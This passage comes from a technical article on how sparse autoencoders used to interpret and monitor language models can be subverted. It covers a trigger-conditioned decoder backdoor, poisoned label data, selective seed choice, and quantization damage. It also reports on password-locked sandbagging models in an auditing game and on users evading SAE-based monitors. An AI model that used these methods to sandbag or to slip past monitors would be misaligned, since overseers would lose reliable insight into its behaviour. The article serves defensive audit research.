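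The poor starting point also makes the Llama result less realistic, because few people would deploy an SAE that removes most of the model's coding ability. The Gemma result is more worrying, since the model solved a median of 66.2% of the tasks with the original SAEs and the attack hardly changed that.

Anyone who read a few of these programs would notice the extra statement, so Ahlers and colleagues also built a version meant to add it only when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, not 2023. They counted a success when the model behaved as intended for both years on the same task.

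This happened on 95.0% to 98.6% of tasks at the first ten layers of Gemma 3. At layer 6, none of the 139 programs written under the 2023 prompt contained the statement, so a tester who never varied the year would have found nothing. But the success rate dropped to 7.9% at layer 10, and the median over all layers was 9.0% for Gemma, 10.1% for Qwen and 14.0% for Llama. The highest rate at any layer was 38.1% for Qwen and 68.3% for Llama.

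The medians may understate the threat because the supplier decides which layers to publish SAEs for. But the practitioner may want an SAE for a different layer, and the backdoor has to work at the layer they choose.

Ahlers and colleagues trained once per layer, used one payload and tested only programming prompts. They describe their success rates as lower bounds because they did not look for the strongest attack. The experiments don't show whether the altered SAEs would also disturb conversations unrelated to code.

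### What the standard quality measures showed

Ahlers and colleagues ran parts of SAEBench on nine pairs of original and altered SAEs, three per model. At these layers, between 85.6% and 98.6% of programs contained the added statement.

One of the measures is loss recovered, which describes how well the model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces its activation:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_base)

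L_base is the prediction error of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the error with the reconstruction inserted, and L_ablated is the error with the activation removed. If these are 3.0, 3.5 and 13.0, the loss recovered is 95%.

| Model | Change in loss recovered | Largest rise in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 to +0.35 points | 0.49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 to −0.53 points | 2.78% |
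| Qwen3 1.7B | −1.11 to −16.33 points | 4.17% |

The attack is visible in one Qwen SAE, whose loss recovered fell from 76.8% to 60.5%. Someone with only the altered copy might still miss it, because 60.5% is within the range of the original Qwen SAEs (21.5% to 76.8%).

The other two SAEBench tests remove latents, one to correct a biased classifier and the other to damage one classifier while sparing related ones. With 20 latents removed, the scores changed by at most 0.011 on the first test and 0.006 on the second. Chanin's smallest reliable difference for the second test was 0.083, on a different SAE and with 50 latents removed. A practitioner comparing a downloaded SAE's score with a published one therefore could not detect a change of 0.006.

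The gap between these small changes and the large change in behaviour may be partly due to the prompts, since SAEBench measures loss recovered and reconstruction error on ordinary web text, while the backdoor affects programming tasks. Reconstruction error also averages over all directions, and a small shift in one direction can have a large effect on later layers. The certificate from Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal would probably also be little help, since it bounds the average prediction error on text from one distribution.

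### The code stays the same

Because the encoder is untouched, the altered SAE computes the same code as the original for any given activation. For a fixed text, the activations reaching the SAE are also the same, because the reconstruction affects only later layers.

A small example shows what does change. Suppose three latents have the values 6, 3 and 2, and their decoder directions in a two-entry activation space are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The supplier changes the middle direction to (0.2, 0.98):

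| | Original SAE | Altered SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 6, 3, 2 | 6, 3, 2 |
| Reconstruction | (7.20, 4.60) | (7.80, 4.54) |

Swapping the dictionaries moves the reconstruction by about 7% of its length. The flip rate between the two SAEs is 0% for any group of latents, and the overlap ratio, Jaccard similarity and rank correlations are all 1. The ratio R of the change in the code to the change in the activation is 0. By these metrics, the interpretation survives the swap perfectly.

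Tests that reword the text are no better at finding the backdoor. The altered SAE has the same margins, sensitivity to paraphrase and vulnerability to one-token attacks as the original. The automatically generated labels should also stay the same, because they depend on which texts activate a latent. For this reason, Ahlers and colleagues left out the SAEBench tests of labels and of classification from latents.

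A tester cannot detect a changed decoder from the SAE's latent activations alone. With a trusted copy of the SAE, the tester can compare the decoder directions latent by latent, or compare the two SAEs' reconstructions of the same model activations. Without a trusted copy, the tester can compare the model's output with and without the SAE, but the result is hard to interpret when unaltered SAEs also change the output a lot, as the original Llama SAEs did.

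Ahlers and colleagues suggest signed files, cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change if a file does) and tests of the combined system on varied prompts, but they did not test any of these defences. A hash shows that a file is the one its publisher released, so it protects against someone swapping the file in transit but not against a dishonest publisher.

### When the SAE only reads

The backdoor works only if the SAE is in the model's forward pass, so that later layers receive its reconstruction. Many monitors only read the SAE's code and leave the model's activations unchanged. Rakuten's filter for personal data works this way, so changing the decoder would not affect it.

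Some people who steer a model are also less exposed. The intervention experiments in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If f is the original code, f′ the edited one and d_i the decoder direction of latent i, the later layers then receive:

x + Σ (f′_i − f_i) · d_i

If nobody edits a latent, this is exactly x, and the altered decoder has no effect. If someone edits a latent, its changed direction still enters the model. Ahlers and colleagues tested only full replacement, so it is unclear how much of their attack would still work in this form.

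A supplier who wanted to defeat a monitor would have to change the encoder instead, for example so that a latent for phone numbers ignores numbers from one country. This attack appears untested. Comparing the encoder's codes with those from a trusted copy would reveal the change if the test texts included numbers from that country. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test might miss it, because it builds its texts from examples that still activate the latent.

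### The text an SAE learns from

Suppliers of training text have less direct control, but their choices can determine whether a concept gets a latent at all. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 latents, the same settings and 400 million tokens of training text. One used the Pile, a large general collection of mostly web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

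A model's refusal direction is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. In one experiment, it took more than 32 latents from an SAE trained on the Pile to reconstruct this direction better than a single latent from an SAE trained on chat data. The most important latent in the chat SAE was active at the end of harmful requests. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction was active on words such as "bomb" and seemed to track any mention of harm. A monitor built on that latent would probably also flag news reports that mention harm.

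Standard measures did little to reveal the problem. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81.2% of the variance in the activations and the Pile SAE explained 75.4%. On the Pile, the chat SAE explained 74.2% and the Pile SAE 80.8%. A supplier who reported only the result on the Pile could make the Pile SAE look as good as the chat SAE.

Kissane and colleagues think the Pile SAE lacks a clean latent for harmful requests because such requests are rare in the Pile and a dictionary of limited size uses its latents for common concepts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) makes the same argument for medicine, where the latents of SAEs trained only on medical text were more specific and interpretable than the medical latents in Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs.

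If this explanation is right, a supplier could weaken a dictionary by leaving texts out of the corpus. Searching the corpus for suspicious passages would not reveal the attack, because there would be none. Flip rate and overlap would not reveal it either, since they measure only the latents that exist. The check that Kissane and colleagues used would work better. It takes a direction known to matter to the model and counts how many latents are needed to reconstruct it. This requires knowing the concept in advance, so the dictionary could still be missing a concept that nobody thought to test.

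The size of the effect is uncertain. Kissane and colleagues studied one small model, used only ReLU SAEs and trained one SAE on each dataset. An SAE's random seed also affects which latents it learns, so part of the difference could be due to chance, although chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 32 latents to one.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, measured a different effect of the corpus by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched latents one-to-one across each pair and counted a match as shared if the two decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents were shared when the training text came from the model itself, and 13% when it came from FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. For Pythia 1.4B, the shares were 71% and 61%.

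Cho and colleagues expected unfamiliar text to make dictionaries less reproducible, and these results fit that. But in four of five models, SAEs trained on either of two web collections had more shared latents than those trained on the model's own text. The researchers suggest that the web collections are varied enough to cover what the models know. So an unfamiliar corpus can make a dictionary less stable, but a broad corpus from outside is not in itself a warning sign.

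A buyer cannot verify a supplied SAE by retraining one on the declared text and comparing the two unless the supplier also discloses the seed and every other setting, and the training can be repeated exactly. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, differing only in seed, shared only 30% of their latents.

Comparing SAEs by performance instead of latents can miss large differences in the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovered much of the functional behaviour of one trained on 500 million, but learning reproducible latents took more data. Good reconstruction scores are therefore weak evidence that a supplier used the text they claim.

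### The text the labels come from

A supplier of label text can change what people read without touching the SAE. The basic problem is older than SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels showed people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

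Annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. They also found one in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for randomly chosen directions, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron represents a specific concept. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora, though any one corpus would have given a convincing label.

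Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. The four corpora occupy different regions of that space, so the top sentences for one neuron come from a different region in each corpus. Sentences close together tend to resemble each other anyway, so the top sentences show a pattern in every corpus.

SAE latents should suffer less from this, because each is active on far fewer texts than a neuron is, and the available evidence is mildly reassuring. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared labels drawn from two corpora for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. The median score on the usual test of how well a label predicts activity was 0.74 for labels from RedPajama and 0.76 for labels from the Pile, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random.

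These scores don't show that the two corpora produced the same labels, because two different labels could each predict activity well on their own corpus. The three readings of neuron 221 might have done this. Many of the latents were also less active on RedPajama than on the Pile, so the choice of corpus can leave some latents with few examples to label.

The choice of examples within a corpus also matters. Labels based only on the strongest examples scored 0.72 on the same test, while labels based on examples from across the activation range scored 0.74. Common practice varies so much that an unusual choice would be hard to notice. *FADE* (2025) describes one study that used the five strongest examples, another that used 10 to 20, and a third that used 40. The studies also used different corpora.

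The closest demonstrated attack on label data concerns image models. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, tested two methods that label a neuron by the images that activate it. In their scenario, an auditor checks a vision model for neurons that respond to skin colour, using images from the model's biased developer. The developer alters the images imperceptibly and leaves the model unchanged.

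With one of the two methods, altering fewer than 10% of the images changed the labels of more than 80% of neurons in the higher layers. Forcing a particular label was harder. At the largest alteration tested, it worked for 57% of neurons in the last layer tested of one network and 32% in the other. Changing 2,532 of 63,296 images turned one neuron's label from "bus" to "bed". The search appears to have run separately for each neuron, so the 80% doesn't mean that one poisoned collection relabelled most of these neurons at once.

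It is unclear how well this would carry over to SAE labels. Text has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel, so a supplier would have to add, remove or replace passages that a reader could inspect. But a label may rest on only 5 to 40 passages, and hardly anybody inspects the passages behind thousands of latents.

None of the measures based on the code would detect a poisoned label, because the latents behave exactly as before. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test would not detect it either, since it leaves the label out by design. The natural check is to score each label on text that the supplier did not choose, in line with Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to use several datasets. This works only for latents that are active often enough on that text to be scored.

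## The developer as adversary

Like an outside supplier, a model's developer can train the SAE, generate the labels, choose the test texts and write the report, but it also trains the model. Scoring labels on text from another source protects a buyer against a dishonest supplier, but outsiders can do this with a developer's SAE only if the developer lets them run it.

Suppose a company gives a regulator a list of active latents as evidence that its model doesn't try to deceive users. The company can train many SAEs by accepted methods and publish the one whose list looks best, without forging anything.

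### Explanations from an interested party

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, made a general argument about this kind of situation. Their subject was automated decisions about people, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, and the algorithms that explain one decision at a time, for example by scoring how much each fact about the applicant counted. The argument runs as follows:

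1. The provider and the reader of the explanation have opposing interests. An applicant may use it to contest the refusal, so the bank prefers an explanation that is hard to contest.
2. An explanation helps the applicant only if it is true.
3. A complicated decision function has no single true explanation. Each method rests on its own assumptions about what it means for a fact to count.
4. The provider can therefore pick from many plausible explanations by choosing the method, its settings, the decision function and the reference data.
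5. An examiner can't prove that the chosen explanation is wrong, because there is no correct one to compare it with.
6. An examiner who can query the system should test its decisions directly and ignore the explanations.

In their experiments, the provider had many explanations to choose from. Four methods gave markedly different scores for the same person and decision function. On a standard credit dataset, each person had more than 100 explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher". Fewer than half of those that worked for one decision function also worked for another.

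The conflict of interest also applies to SAEs, though it mostly disappears when the developer's own staff use latents to find faults. The need for true interpretations applies fully, since an auditor may approve a release because they read that no deception latents were active.

The claim that no true explanation exists applies only partly to SAEs. Many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and the training objective doesn't identify any one of them as correct. But an examiner can test whether a latent is active on a text, how well its label predicts this, and whether removing its direction changes the model's output. Bordt and colleagues similarly accept that checks can rule out unreasonable methods but can't settle which of two reasonable ones is more correct.

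The advice to query the system and ignore the explanations is the weakest fit for SAEs. Queries reveal only the behaviour that the examiner's prompts trigger, and people look inside models partly because a model may behave differently outside the test. The underlying principle, that the examiner should design and run the tests, still applies. Here, the examiner would train their own probes and dictionaries on the model's activations instead of relying on the developer's.

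### Choices that need no tampering

A developer has to choose a layer, a dictionary width, a sparsity level (k in a TopK SAE) and a random seed. Five layers, four widths, four values of k and ten seeds already give 800 dictionaries, and a researcher could defend any of them.

A developer's choice of k and of which layers to report affects what a reader sees. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, raising k from 32 to 128 cut the sensitivity of rare latents by 14.8 points. In Bolik and colleagues' experiments, many of the latents that disappeared when a phrase grew longer had been active at an earlier layer. A developer who reports only a late layer could therefore truthfully say that a latent was inactive there, even though the model had used the information earlier.

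The seed is the hardest choice to question, because there is no technical reason to prefer one over another. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how much the seed matters by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. All 96 trained on the same text in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

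For each latent in one SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues looked for a latent in each of the others whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. If X_i of the N other SAEs contain such a match, the latent's estimated reappearance probability is:

p̂_i = X_i / N

With N = 95, a latent matched in 71 SAEs scores 0.75, which is about the average. A latent counts as stable if it scores at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more SAEs) and unstable if it scores at most 0.05 (four or fewer). Of the latents, 52.2% were stable, 9.8% were unstable, and 38% were in between.

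The shares depend on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Among the TopK SAEs, a larger k improved reconstruction but made the latents less reproducible. Even a well-meaning developer who picks k by reconstruction quality will get a dictionary that depends more on its seed. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

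If a latent for deceiving users has the average reappearance probability of 0.75, a developer who trains ten SAEs has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of getting at least one without it. For a latent that reappears 95% of the time, the chance is still 40%.

Two findings limit this kind of selection. Unstable latents mostly track spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones. A safety-relevant concept may therefore be more likely to have a stable latent, although GPT-2 is a small, old model and poorly suited to testing this.

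The other finding is that the unstable latents of different SAEs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differ. Suppose one SAE has a latent in direction d, and another has two latents in the same plane, 50 degrees to either side of d. The second SAE can rebuild d exactly by adding its two latents, but neither counts as a match because its cosine similarity with d is only 0.64. The second SAE's code still contains the information, spread over two latents with different labels. A developer could choose the second SAE if those labels sound harmless.

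High label scores don't rule this out. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Many of the labels still predicted activity well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

To find latents missing from the developer's SAE, an examiner has to start from independently trained SAEs and look for matches in the developer's. Starting from the developer's SAE shows only which of its latents the other SAEs lack. A typical SAE lacks a match for about a quarter of another's latents by chance, or roughly 4,000 out of 16,384, so a missing latent is evidence of selection only if the examiner named the concept before looking.

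### A developer reading its own model

OpenAI has published an example of a developer applying its own SAE to its own models. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) looks for the latents behind two kinds of bad behaviour. After fine-tuning, one model gave inaccurate health information and was misaligned more broadly. Another sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

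They estimated how much each latent contributed to a given answer. If a is the activation vector, ā its average over many prompts, d the latent's decoder direction and g the gradient of the answer's prediction error with respect to a, the estimate is:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

If g · d is −0.4 and the activation lies 3 units above average along d, then δ = 1.2. Resetting the activation to its average along d would raise the error by about 1.2, so the latent made this answer more likely. They averaged δ over the prompt and compared bad answers with good answers to the same prompts, using 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second. They then checked the 100 latents with the largest difference by steering the model with each one.

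The same latent ranked first in both cases. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other latent tested.

This is better evidence than a label alone, because the steering test measures behaviour and the finding reflected poorly on the company's models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compared their ranking with a simpler one based on how much each latent's activity differed between a misaligned and an aligned model. The simpler list contained fewer latents that could change the behaviour, but both rankings are reasonable, and an honest developer could publish either.

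GPT-5 described the texts that most activated the top latent as "long-form political argumentation" and the answers produced by steering as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The researchers chose to call it the "provocative" feature, but someone who wanted a milder report could have used the first description without saying anything false. OpenAI's own model also graded the steered answers. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the models and the SAE.

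### When the deployed model differs from the one studied

A developer may study one version of a model and deploy another simply to save money. Companies often quantize a model before deployment, storing its weights with fewer bits, and check that its predictions have not got worse. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tests whether the SAE's latents are preserved as well.

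He ran the same text through Gemma 2 2B at full precision and with rounded weights, and encoded the layer 12 activations from both runs with the same SAE. For each latent active on more than 0.1% of tokens, he calculated the correlation between its values in the two runs. He counted a latent as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Latents surviving |
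|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

Lower perplexity means better predictions, so the 7-bit model looked better than the original even though nearly a fifth of its latents fell below the cutoff. The 6-bit model looked slightly worse than the original in this test and slightly better in a second test with more context, yet about half of its latents had changed. All of these latents still had a correlation of at least 0.5, so they were degraded but not destroyed.

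The perplexity figures call for some caution because they depend heavily on the test. At full precision, the model's perplexity was 459 in the main test and 46 in the second. Duan also simulated a simple form of rounding on two small models, while deployed systems often use more careful methods. At 8 bits, almost every latent survived.

As with reworded text, some changes in the latents may correctly reflect changes in the activations. But labels and thresholds chosen on the original model may no longer fit. Duan did not test whether the changes would affect an audit or a steering experiment.

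Four simple statistics from the full-precision model predicted which latents survived quantization, with an AUROC of 0.97. At 6 bits, 92% of latents in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. An examiner can use these statistics to flag latents at risk, and a dishonest developer could use them to choose a monitor that will fail after deployment.

### Models built to mislead an examiner

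Researchers have already altered networks to deceive an interpretability method. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) worked with feature visualizations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate one unit of an image classifier as strongly as possible. They added a small circuit that distinguishes these images from natural photographs, so that a unit could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a donut. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They mention that a startup might do this to hide behaviour from a regulator's audit, though they don't know whether this will become realistic.

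For language models, the closest test of a hostile developer is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that hide their abilities during an evaluation. A red team trained five versions of a model, two of which performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to find those two without knowing how the red team had trained them.

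The blue team lost, classifying one of the five models correctly at first and two after it gained permission to fine-tune them. The most effective method was training a model on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that task. This training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

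The blue team didn't use SAEs in the contest because training one for each model would have taken significant time and effort. Taylor and colleagues tried them afterwards, when they already knew the answers, using Goodfire's public SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B. The red team had made both sandbaggers from that model.

Some of the strongest latents on the sandbagging models had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal, and these appeared less often on the original model. One latent, labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect, was relatively more active during tests in Cedar, one of the sandbagging models. But this difference appeared only after adjusting for the latent's lower activity on ordinary chats, and it tracked the amount of sandbagging only weakly. The latent also wasn't among the strongest, and the comparison needed the original model and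 the password, which the blue team didn't have.

The SAE labels could also raise false alarms. On the same tests, the most active latent in the original, honest model had a label about refusing an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything. Taylor and colleagues remained "largely divided" about whether SAEs would have helped.

That is a fair reading of weak evidence in both directions. They examined only the two sandbagging fine-tunes in detail, so they couldn't estimate how often honest fine-tuned models would look suspicious. The SAEs were trained on the original model and may have fit the altered ones badly. The follow-up also didn't include a model trained specifically to fool an SAE, though a developer with full control could try to make one.

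### What an examiner may demand to see

Bordt and colleagues distinguish an examiner who can only query a system from one who also sees its code and training data. An SAE audit has more intermediate levels:

| The examiner receives | They can check | The developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| A report | Whether its claims are consistent | All the evidence |
| Answers to their own prompts | The model's behaviour | All internal evidence |
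| The SAE's latents on their own texts | Labels, sensitivity and flip rates | The choice of SAE and model version |
| Activations on their own texts | The same, with their own probes and SAEs | The model version |
| The weights | Also the effect of removing latents, and differences between versions | Whether it deploys those weights |

European law now gives regulators some of this access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to request technical documentation from providers of general-purpose models, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market.

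An evaluation can consist entirely of prompts and answers, so the power to run one doesn't guarantee access to activations. Article 92 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording could cover activations and weights but mentions neither. The code of practice that companies can use to demonstrate compliance is voluntary, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes that Meta has not signed it.

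Regulators can also request documents and interview employees, and workers can report violations confidentially, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. These measures may be more useful against selective reporting than any test of the published SAE, because training logs and employees can reveal that a developer chose it from 800 dictionaries, which can't be detected from the SAE alone.

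### Measures that fit this adversary

A perturbation budget doesn't limit the developer, which has already chosen the model and the SAE. If it trains 800 SAEs and reports the one that changes least under one-token edits, the reported figure is correct and any guarantee behind it holds. But neither shows whether the dictionary has a latent for the behaviour the regulator cares about, and tightening the budget or searching it more thoroughly wouldn't show this either.

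An examiner with access to activations could check the developer's selection by training several SAEs with different seeds, listing their latents for a few concepts named in advance, and looking for matches in the developer's dictionary. Because a concept can be spread over several latents, the examiner should also count how many of the developer's latents it takes to reconstruct each concept's direction, as Kissane and colleagues did for refusal.

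Gerasimov and colleagues offer a less adversarial option. They built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often across several SAEs and trained it briefly, and it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This dictionary depends much less on any one seed, though it may leave out a real concept that only half of the SAEs found. SAEs trained on the same unsuitable text can also all lack the same latent, and adding more seeds won't fix that.

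If independent training is too expensive, the developer can at least commit to its choices before seeing any results. It would declare the layer, width, sparsity, training text, labelling method, test texts and number of SAEs it will train. No one has to agree that these are the best settings, which avoids Bordt and colleagues' objection that an examiner can't prove a particular setting wrong. The examiner could then draw the seed at random. In the earlier example, the chance that the published SAE lacks the deception latent would fall from 94% to 25%. With three random seeds, the chance that all three SAEs lack it is under 2%.

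The tests also have to run on the weights that users will get. An examiner who has both versions can repeat Duan's comparison for the latents that the audit relies on, since an average over thousands of others could hide a failure in those few. The same check is needed if the developer fine-tunes the model after the audit. A developer could still serve different weights from the ones it handed over. If the public service reveals next-token probabilities, an examiner could detect a large difference by comparing them with the audited copy's.

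## How the assumed adversary changes the conclusion

Training rival dictionaries and checking the deployed weights are worth the effort when a developer has a reason to mislead. Most people who use an SAE face a different adversary, or none, so they can reach a different conclusion from the same test results.

### One monitor, four verdicts

Imagine a health insurer whose chatbot runs on an open model. An SAE reads the model's activations without altering them, and one of its latents has the label "requests for medical advice". Whenever this latent is active, the chatbot offers the customer a call with a nurse. The SAE came with a sheet of test results, invented here for illustration:

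- The latent is active on 94% of requests for medical advice in everyday wording, and on 3% of other messages.
- A search for the most damaging one-token edit silences the latent on 70% of requests, and the chatbot still answers them.

| Adversary | What they can change | What reveals the problem | What misses it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing on purpose, though wording varies | Average sensitivity and false alarms on ordinary messages | Reconstruction error, dictionary-wide flip rate | Fit for use |
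| User | The prompt | A search against the monitor's decision, with a check that the chatbot still answers | Average sensitivity to paraphrase | Unfit if many users want to evade it |
| Supplier | Training text, label text or the SAE file | The insurer's own labelled messages, comparison with a trusted copy | Flip rate, overlap and sensitivity on the supplier's texts | Open until the insurer runs its own test |
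| Developer | The model, the SAE, the test texts and the report | Independently trained SAEs, tests on the deployed weights | Every measure computed on the published SAE alone | None possible from the sheet |

With no adversary, the sheet is enough to judge the monitor. If the insurer gets 10,000 messages a day and 500 of them ask for medical advice, the monitor misses 30 requests and offers 285 unnecessary calls, which is probably acceptable if the monitor is only a convenience.

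Some customers may want an answer without the nurse. Let q be the share of requests that come from people trying to evade the monitor, w their success rate, and a the ordinary miss rate. Then:

overall miss rate = (1 − q) · a + q · w

A monitor that misses 6% of ordinary requests (a = 0.06) and 70% of requests from evaders (w = 0.70) misses 33 of the 500 requests if evaders send 1% of them, and 94 if they send 20%. The share sent by evaders, q, is probably tiny for a monitor that looks for offers of free help. For a monitor that looks for requests about growing pathogens, most of the requests that matter come from people with a reason to hide them, so q is close to 1 and the 94% detection rate on ordinary requests is nearly irrelevant.

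If a dishonest supplier wrote the sheet, the test messages might all have been about physical illness in adults, and a latent that ignores questions about children or mental health could still score 94%. The insurer can check for this by labelling a few hundred of its own messages. Ahlers and colleagues needed only 25 programming tasks to train a working backdoor into a decoder, but that attack is a smaller worry here because the monitor reads only the latent activations.

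Finally, suppose the model's developer tells a regulator that only 2% of its chatbot's conversations ask for medical advice, so stricter rules shouldn't apply. The figure may be accurate for the published dictionary but higher for one trained from another seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* warns that honest researchers can make the same kind of error. If they build classifiers from many SAEs and keep the one with the best test score, they can wrongly conclude that SAEs beat other methods, because they used the test data to choose the classifier. The regulator could guard against this by having the developer commit to a dictionary before seeing the test messages.

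### The argument against monitoring

Li and colleagues conclude that, without further processing, SAE codes "might be ill-suited for applications in model monitoring and oversight". A blunter version would be that latents flip under tiny edits, so SAE interpretations are unfit for monitoring. That conclusion needs four further premises:

1. The edits leave the meaning of the request intact.
2. The adversary knows the model and the SAE.
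3. The monitor reads the latents that flip, at the token where they flip.
4. Another kind of monitor would do better.

Some of the example edits in Li and colleagues' paper replace the word that carries the topic, so the latents may have changed correctly. The best reply to this objection is that a garbled prompt is still a successful evasion if it gets the user the answer they wanted. A simple test would be to send the attacked prompts to the model and grade whether the replies answer the original requests, but nobody appears to have done this.

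**Knowledge.** Most customers of a commercial service can't run the search because they can't download the model's weights. But a company that builds on someone else's closed model can't see the activations either. For this case, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) suggests running a smaller open model alongside the closed one and monitoring that, as Rakuten does. An adversary can then download the monitored model, though not a privately trained SAE. Users can also learn from the monitor's visible actions. The insurer's customer can infer from each offer of a nurse that the latent was active, and can reword the request until the offers stop.

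Li and colleagues read the SAE code at one token, after a phrase they had added. A real monitor may read elsewhere, and this can change what it measures. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) scored prompts by whether their raw activations were closer to the average for harmful or for harmless prompts, first at the end of the user's request and again at the last token before the model's reply. The models' own refusals caught 32% of the harmful prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, the score caught 23% at the end of the request and 44% just before the reply.

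The later reading does better largely because it reflects the model's decision to refuse. To show this, Mishra and colleagues used prompts that one model refuses and another answers. Let π_AB be the probability that model A's score is higher on a prompt A refused than on one A answered, among the prompts on which A and B disagree. Their statistic is:

Π_AB = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both models' scores depended only on the prompt, and in the same way, then when π_AB was 0.7, π_BA would have to be 0.3, and Π would be 0. The median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. A user who talks the model into complying therefore tends to lower the later score too, so the monitor is weakest on the prompts where the operator needs it most.

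Reading every token would make a latent harder to hide, but a user who knows the operator does this can search for inputs that hide the latent from the combined score. Combining tokens can also reduce accuracy. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), classifiers did substantially worse when they averaged raw activations over all tokens than when they read only the last token. An operator may therefore have a good reason to read a single position, as the premise assumes.

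The usual alternative to an SAE is a probe on raw activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have turned such probes from diagnostic tools into safety monitors. These probes tend to beat SAEs on ordinary tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, adding SAE classifiers to a set of standard methods slightly lowered the average score over 113 tasks.

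Fomin tested classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets they had not seen in training. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for one on sparse autoencoder latents. On Gemma 3 27B, the latents did better, with 76.2% accuracy compared with 68.3% for raw activations. Published scores for raw-activation probes can also overstate how well they handle unfamiliar prompts, since the Llama probe scored 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

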